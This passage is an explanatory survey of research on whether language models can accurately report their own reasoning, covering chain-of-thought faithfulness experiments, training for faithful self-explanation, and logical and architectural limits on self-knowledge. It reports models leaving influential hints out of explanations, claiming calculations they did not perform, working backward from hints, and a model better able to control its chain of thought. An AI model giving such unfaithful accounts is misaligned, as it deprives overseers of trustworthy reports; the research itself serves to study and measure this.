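*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the main earlier experiments. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models misleading cues, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or an opinion from a supposed expert. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

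Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with public weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Three ways of deciding what counts as an acknowledgment gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases. This makes small differences between models meaningless, but it doesn't explain a range of 50 points.

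Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges one kind of influence may therefore be weak evidence of how often it acknowledges another.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint in the prompt. Suppose the prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. The model may look harder at C, find a good argument for it and write that down. The argument could be what settled the answer, but the explanation would still be incomplete, and it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the professor's opinion had influenced the model. A model that sees only the prompt with the hint can't compare its answer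 with the one it would have given without the hint.

### Explanations that help to predict

The test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where models use another model's explanations to predict its answers to similar questions, doesn't depend on catching a model out. They predict each answer both with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

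$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the score is $0.09/0.30 = 0.3$. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations carried some information about how it decides.

But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

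An explanation can also pass this test without describing how the model works. Anyone who believed Claude's claim that it carries the 1 would predict its next sum correctly. Even a wrong answer might not show that the claim is false, because someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and so does a model whose rough estimate is 88 instead of 92.

### Reasoning before the answer

Claude explained its sum after answering, so the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can be one of the causes of the answer. If a model can't solve a problem in a single pass through its layers, it has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued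 something similar about people in 1980, that they report their thoughts more reliably while working on a problem than when asked for reasons afterwards.

Anthropic's researchers found both faithful and unfaithful examples of Claude's accounts of its reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it had active features representing the step it described, finding the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward, choosing intermediate steps that would lead there. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of an unfaithful account than the working backward, because the researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what the model does and could have missed a calculation.

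*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it | Plant a hint and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Writing gives the model room to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Remove or damage steps and see whether the answer suffers as expected |
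| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the text, keeping its meaning, and see whether accuracy falls |

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and reworded the written reasoning of Claude models. According to Young, they found that the models' answers depended on this reasoning much more on some tasks than on others.

Young also compared the reasoning that models write before answering with the text of their answers. Using a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 percent of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6 percent of the answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognize a hint's influence and then suppress it. That seems too strong to me, because an answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, and the count may include reasoning that mentions a hint without admitting to following it. But the gap suggests that people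 who see only the final answer miss much of the information in the reasoning.

The advantage of written reasoning may shrink as models need it less. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". They add that OpenAI's tests suggested the model's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations, and that it was substantially better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Anthropic's latest tests still show unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. The companies made these measurements themselves, using different methods, and no leading developer publishes tests for all three kinds of failure.

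### Training models to explain themselves

Nobody has a collection of true explanations to use as training examples, but developers can measure what influences a particular model and train it to report that.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, removed one word at a time from a text and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer $\hat y$:

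$$I(w) = P(\hat y \mid x) - P(\hat y \mid x \text{ without } w)$$

The researchers then trained the model to name the word with the largest effect on its answer. An explanation passed if removing the word it named changed the answer. When the task was to judge the mood of short texts, the share of explanations that passed rose from 14 to 25.5 percent for the larger of two small models. This is better than it looks, because even the words the researchers had identified passed only about 30 percent of the time. Models trained to name important words also got better at editing a text to reverse their own answer, so they had learned more than a set way of phrasing explanations.

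Cheah and colleagues inserted a random word or someone's opinion into a question, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to mention the insertion in its explanation if and only if it had changed the model's answer. For random words, the correlation $\phi$ between mentioning the word and being influenced by it rose to 0.536 for a Llama model and 0.404 for a Qwen model. When the researchers instead trained models only to answer yes or no to whether the insertion had changed their answer, the models learned to do so but still often wrote in their explanations that the word had no effect.

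For inserted opinions, the paper reports the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a copying error. The skill barely carried over between the two kinds of insertion. The Llama model that had learned it on random words reached 0.178 on opinions, but there was no such effect in the other direction or in the Qwen model.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* trained an explaining model to describe what activation patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. The researchers inserted each pattern into the explaining model as if it were a word. They scored descriptions of new patterns out of 100, and also measured how well descriptions of entire activations predicted when those activations would occur.

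| Model that gives the explanation | Single features | Entire activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, much larger | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The paper describes the model's lead over the larger one as privileged access, but the close relative did just as well. Some of the larger model's disadvantage also came from the format of the activations. Before the researchers trained a translation between the two formats, the larger model scored only 12.6 on entire activations. The explaining model seems to have learned to interpret a format that it shares with its relatives. This could be very useful to people who study models, but the researchers had to pick out each pattern and give it to the model. The experiment doesn't show that a model can notice such a pattern while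 working on something else.

### Access to the process, or a learned theory?

A model trained to give true explanations might have gained some access to the process behind its answers, or it might have learned a better theory of how models like it behave. For example, in the experiments with inserted opinions, a model could learn that an opinion probably influenced its answer whenever the question is hard and the answer agrees with the opinion. Another model could apply the same rule to those answers.

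In an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, models reported the weights they had learned to use in decisions. The weights were random, so the models could not have based their reports on a theory from pretraining text. When the researchers also trained models on examples of correct reports, the models' reports became more accurate, including on other decisions. This training may have improved the models' access to their own processes, or it may only have made them better at retrieving a description of the weights that they had stored while learning to use them.

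Researchers could tell these apart by changing the process after training and checking whether the account changes with it. Suppose a model has learned to choose apartments mainly by size and to report this correctly. The researchers alter its activations so that it chooses mainly by light, then ask how much weight it gives each feature before it makes another choice. If the model were relying on a stored description, it would still answer "size", and it would have no new choices from which to infer the change. If it answered "light", the researchers would also have to ask what other people care about, in case the change had only made the word "light" more likely.

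Cheah and colleagues' experiment allows a check that takes less work. They used the model from before training to determine which insertions mattered, and did not measure how much training had changed its decisions. If the old and new decisions differ and an explanation matches the old one, the explanation comes from something the model memorized.

Researchers could run a stricter test on addition if they could build two copies of a model that give the same answer to every sum, one by carrying and the other by parallel paths. They would train both to explain themselves on tasks other than arithmetic, then ask each how it adds. Because their answers to sums would be identical, a theory based on behavior would give the same account of both. If each copy described its own method, it would have some access to the process.

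## Are there limits to self-knowledge that no training can remove?

Developers may learn to train models that describe their own workings much better than today's models do, but some limits would remain. Logic restricts what any reasoner can correctly predict or prove about itself. Time and computing power restrict how far ahead a system can predict its own behavior. The design of current transformers restricts which of its own activations a model can read, although a different design could change that.

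### Defying one's own prediction

Suppose someone asks a language model to predict whether its next answer will be "yes" or "no", and then to give the opposite of what it predicted. If the model follows the instruction, its prediction will be wrong. Training can't fix this, because a model that is better at following instructions will make the prediction wrong more often.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) gives the general argument. Suppose a program $A$ can predict every program that answers yes or no. Given a description of a program $p$ and an input $x$, it works out the answer $A(p, x)$ that $p$ will give. Then someone could write a program $R$ that takes a description $p$, uses $A$ to find out what $p$ would answer when given its own description, and answers the opposite:

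$$R(p) = \text{not } A(p, p)$$

When $R$ is given its own description, it answers $R(R) = \text{not } A(R, R)$. But if $A$ predicts correctly, then $A(R, R) = R(R)$, so $R(R)$ would have to be the opposite of itself, and no such $A$ can exist. Any real predictor will be wrong about $R$ or give no answer. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this to a decision-maker who answers questions about her own future decisions. She must sometimes be wrong or admit that she doesn't know.

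The argument doesn't rule out someone else predicting her. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) points out that another agent needs only slightly more computing power than she has, and can keep the prediction in a sealed envelope so that she can't defy it. Lloyd recalls spending a long time over a restaurant menu, feeling that he might order anything, while his wife knew exactly what he would have.

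A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that some programs can obtain their own code and simulate it for a limited number of steps, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds on this result. So the argument doesn't show that a system can't contain a full description of itself, though people sometimes claim it does.

Many systems react to predictions about themselves without completely reversing them. Suppose a model puts in less effort when it announces a higher chance of success, so that after it announces a probability $p$, its real chance is $0.9 - 0.5p$. If it announces 90 percent, its real chance is only 45 percent. But if it announces 60 percent, its real chance is 60 percent, and the forecast is right. A correct forecast always exists if the real chance changes smoothly with the announced one. It may not exist if the real chance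 jumps, for example if the model succeeds whenever it announces less than 50 percent and fails otherwise.

### Proving one's own reliability

A reasoner that works only by formal proof might want to prove that whatever it can prove is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it can't, if it is consistent and its axioms are strong enough to do arithmetic and describe its own proofs. In plain words, his theorem is that if such a reasoner can prove "if I can prove $P$, then $P$ is true", it can already prove $P$. Writing $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable" and $\vdash$ for "the reasoner can prove", this is

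$$\text{if } \vdash \Box P \to P, \text{ then } \vdash P$$

For example, suppose the reasoner can prove that if it ever proves a certain bridge safe, the bridge is safe. This sounds like modest self-confidence. But the reasoner can then prove that the bridge is safe without any information about the bridge. To see why, let $L$ be the sentence "If $L$ is provable, then the bridge is safe". (Gödel found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves like this in the language of arithmetic.)

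1. If $L$ is provable, the reasoner can also prove that $L$ is provable. Combining this with $L$, it can prove that the bridge is safe. So if $L$ is provable, "the bridge is safe" is provable too, and the reasoner can prove this fact about itself.
2. The reasoner trusts its own proofs about the bridge. It can therefore prove that if $L$ is provable, the bridge is safe.
3. But that is the sentence $L$, so the reasoner has now proved $L$.
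4. It can therefore prove that $L$ is provable, and together with $L$ this gives a proof that the bridge is safe.

The claim "the bridge is safe" can be replaced with "0 = 1". A reasoner that could prove its own general reliability could prove that if it proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1. So only an inconsistent reasoner can prove that it is reliable in general.

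This limit matters less than it seems to. An inconsistent reasoner can prove anything, including its own reliability, so such a proof would be no more reassuring than a witness's statement that he is honest. Assurance has to come from outside the reasoner. Breitner's proof that con-leche never accepts a false proof, for instance, assumes that standard set theory is sound.

Löb's theorem causes more trouble for a machine that builds a successor or rewrites its own code. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 result that an agent relying on proof can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. In a chain of such agents, each would have a weaker logic than the one before. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove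 theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge and belief, because the usual rules lead to contradictions once an agent can reflect on itself.

### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A reasoner that uses probabilities can do much better. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that gives every sentence in a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities day by day. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. They require that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits. This rules out any lasting bias that an efficient strategy could detect, because some trader could keep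 making money from it.

Many good properties follow from this one requirement. For example, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, long before it can calculate that digit.

The sentences can also be about the algorithm's own probabilities. Take a series of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ that a program can easily generate, and let $P_n$ be the probabilities on day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the probability of $\phi_n$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and not too close to either, then

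$$P_n\big(\text{“}a < P_n(\phi_n) < b\text{”}\big) \to 1$$

as the days go by. If the probability lies clearly outside this range, the algorithm's confidence that it lies inside goes to 0. In the long run, the algorithm is nearly always right about what it believes.

This holds even for sentences designed to cause trouble, such as "My probability for this sentence is below one half." If the reasoner gives this a probability of 0.3, the sentence is true, so 0.3 looks much too low. Any probability of 0.5 or more makes it false, so 0.8 looks much too high. This switch from true to false at 0.5 is the kind of jump that leaves no correct forecast.

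To see what the algorithm does, take one such sentence for each day, $\chi_n$, which is true exactly when $P_n(\chi_n) < 0.5$. If its price were clearly below 50 cents, traders would know that the share was going to pay a dollar, and they would buy until the price rose. If it were clearly above 50 cents, they would know that the share was going to pay nothing, and they would sell. The theorem is that

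$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P_n(\chi_n) = 0.5$$

The price settles so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The share of these sentences that turn out true also keeps returning to about one half, so 50 percent is a sensible probability for them. The reasoner knows that its probability is very close to one half, but not whether it is just below.

The algorithm also learns to trust itself. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a claim a probability above 70 percent, it already gives the claim a probability of about 70 percent or more. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm doesn't prove its own reliability. It becomes nearly certain that its axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any length that a program can compute, but it never becomes certain that they are consistent in general.

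These guarantees apply in the long run and may take extremely long to become useful. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and nobody has shown that a language model meets their requirement. Still, the theorems show that self-reference does not rule out accurate self-knowledge.

### The cost of predicting oneself

A real system also has to predict itself in a limited time. Lloyd considers decision-makers with a deadline, whose silence counts as "no". In principle, anyone can predict such a decision by simulating the decision-maker until the deadline. But suppose some method could predict every such decision within the deadline. A decision-maker could then apply it to herself and do the opposite, still on time, which is the same contradiction as before. So any method that works for every decision must sometimes take longer than the decision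 itself.

Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself. His proof shows this only for some decisions, and there are shortcuts for others. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million steps. But anyone can predict the result with the formula

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}001}{2} = 500{,}000{,}500{,}000$$

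Suppose a program starts with 3 and squares it a billion times, keeping only the remainder from division by a 600-digit number after each squaring. If that number is the product of two large primes, someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut to calculate the result quickly. Without the primes, the only known way to predict the result is to do the squarings one after another. A regularity in a system's behavior therefore helps with prediction only if the predictor can find it.

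A language model may easily predict that its reply will be polite and in English, because nearly all its replies are. But predicting the last sentence of a long story probably requires writing most of the story. The models Binder and colleagues tested failed to predict the main characters of stories they would write. A model could write a draft and describe that, but the prediction would then take as much computation as writing the story. If the model picks its words partly at random, even a perfect simulation gives only probabilities for what it will write next time.

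The number of layers in a model also limits what it can work out about itself before it writes anything. A model with 80 layers has 80 sequential steps to produce each token. If it needs 75 of them to work out its response, only five are left to work out the property someone asked about. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that a single pass through a transformer can solve only a limited class of problems, and add that writing out intermediate steps partly overcomes this limit. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), any problem a computer can solve can be broken into steps that each need only a fixed amount of communication within the model, provided the model can write enough tokens. So the number of layers mainly limits what a model can report without first writing out intermediate steps.

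### What a transformer can read of its own past

*Apertus* (2025) describes a fully open model whose larger version has 80 layers. Each layer produces a list of 8,192 numbers, so the model computes $80 \times 8{,}192 = 655{,}360$ layer outputs at each position in the text. It then chooses one token from a vocabulary of 131,072. By the formula in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ carry at most $n \log_2 |V|$ bits of information. For a single token this is

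$$\log_2 131{,}072 = 17 \text{ bits}$$

No transformer of this kind can write a complete record of its own activity. If each layer output takes up 16 bits, the model would need about 617,000 tokens to write down all the layer outputs for one position, more than nine times the longest text it supports. Each of those tokens would also produce another 655,360 layer outputs to record, so the model would fall further behind with every token it wrote.

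But these numbers overstate how much information a model could report. Each layer adds to the list it receives, so the outputs of different layers overlap heavily. Useful self-reports are also short. A model needs only one bit to report whether it was guessing, just as a person can report a headache without describing her neurons. A token's capacity is too low for a complete self-report but ample for an accurate summary.

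The design also restricts what a model can read from earlier positions. At each position, a layer uses stored information from the earlier ones, but only from what the layers below it computed there. If $h_\ell(s)$ is the list after layer $\ell$ at position $s$, then

$$\text{layer } \ell \text{ at position } t \text{ reads } h_{\ell-1}(s) \text{ for } s \le t$$

The top layer therefore reads the output of layer 79 at earlier positions, and no layer reads the output of layer 80. The model uses that output only to choose a token. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 51 percent and "Lyon" 49 percent, and writes "Paris". If someone then asks how sure it was, it can read the word but not the probabilities. It would have to estimate them from the outputs of lower layers, and the estimate may be close.

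A model can know about its past through its stored states as well as its own text. In ordinary models, only the final layer's output has to pass through a token before it can influence later reasoning states. *Tyler* (2026), which proposes a method for reasoning without words, wrongly claims this of every reasoning state. In *Latent Introspection*, a Qwen model detected concepts that researchers had injected earlier in the conversation. Thebes explains in *qwen introspection* that the researchers stopped the injection before asking about it and had written the model's earlier reply themselves. The text therefore contained no clue, so the signal must have come from the stored states.

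Still, when a model computes something in its late layers, later positions can use it only in their own late layers. A result that first appears after layer 70 can enter at layer 71 at the earliest, which leaves ten layers to process it. To process it from the bottom layer up, the model has to put it into words.

Other designs relax these restrictions. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) made the highest layers' earlier outputs available to all later computation, and *The Recurrent Transformer* (2026) pursues a related idea with a method meant to keep training efficient. *Tyler* lets a model feed lists of numbers back to itself in place of words. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a list of 2,560 numbers can carry about 2,700 times as much information as a token. But people can't read these lists as they read words, so a design that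 improves a model's access to its own reasoning may make that reasoning harder for people to check.

### No memory of its own training

A model also has little evidence about how it came to be the way it is. Training adjusts its parameters but doesn't leave it a record of which texts caused which adjustments. *Apertus* reports a training method that largely prevents a model from reciting passages, even those it has seen 128 times, so a model may have learned from a text it can't reproduce. For similar reasons, Mestre and Anthropic could not have settled their dispute by asking Claude where it had learned about the viral enzymes.

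Reading its own parameters wouldn't be practical for a model either. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, which at one token each would fill the longest text it supports about a million times. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that any deployed language model can read or control its own parameters.

A model learns how to talk about itself largely from what people have written about themselves and about earlier AI systems. Lindsey notes that this text includes demonstrations of introspection. When a model writes that it is unsure, it may only be repeating how people or earlier systems express doubt in similar situations. Developers can teach a model some of what it doesn't know about itself by training it on measurements of its own behavior or giving it documents about how they made it, but an outsider could learn the same things from the same sources.

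### Does Gödel's theorem apply only to machines?

The diagonal argument behind Gödel's theorem applies to any reasoner, whatever it is made of. People sometimes infer from the theorem that machines have a weakness that human minds don't share, and Lloyd cites the physicist Roger Penrose, who contends that people are not subject to the halting problem. But the sentence "Ruth will never believe this sentence" shows how the argument applies to a person. If Ruth believes it, she is wrong. If she never does, she misses a truth. Her friends can believe it without difficulty because they are not Ruth, and a computer could too for the same reason.

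*Gödel, Tarski, Turing and the conundrum of free will* (2014) applies the same reasoning to a human agent. Lloyd's results cover anything whose decisions a computer could simulate in principle, which includes people under the known laws of physics. Penrose would deny that a computer could fully simulate a brain, but that is a claim about physics that Gödel's theorem doesn't establish.

The usual reply, that a mathematician can see the truth of a Gödel sentence that its own formal system can't prove, holds only if she knows that the system is consistent. Another machine that assumed the system was consistent could draw the same conclusion. If she is a consistent formal reasoner herself, there is a Gödel sentence that she can't prove either.

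Language models fall outside Löb's theorem more clearly than mathematicians do. They don't meet the theorem's conditions because they don't derive their answers from fixed axioms and they sometimes contradict themselves, but this doesn't make them any more reliable.

The diagonal argument also explains little about language models' errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses it to prove that every computable language model must give false answers. In outline, the proof lists all the models and sets the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about question 1, the second about question 2, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a refinement makes each wrong about infinitely many. But the proof depends on choosing the correct answers to make the models wrong, and facts about birthdays or chemistry are not chosen that way.

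Errors can be infinite in number and still very rare. There are infinitely many powers of two, for example, but they make up only 20 of the first million whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the earlier theorem and proves that, with enough good training data, the probability of such errors can be made arbitrarily small. According to *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), computability theory does imply a trade-off between avoiding errors by abstaining and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions.

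Most of the failures researchers have measured so far have more ordinary causes. ChatGPT forecast that it would solve six times as many conjectures as it did, but not because it acted to make the forecast wrong. Claude wrongly reported that it had carried the 1 when adding, but no theorem prevents a model from learning to describe its method of addition. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem does bear on training a model to report honestly, but the impossibility arises from evaluators' mistakes and would hold even for a system that never reasoned about itself.
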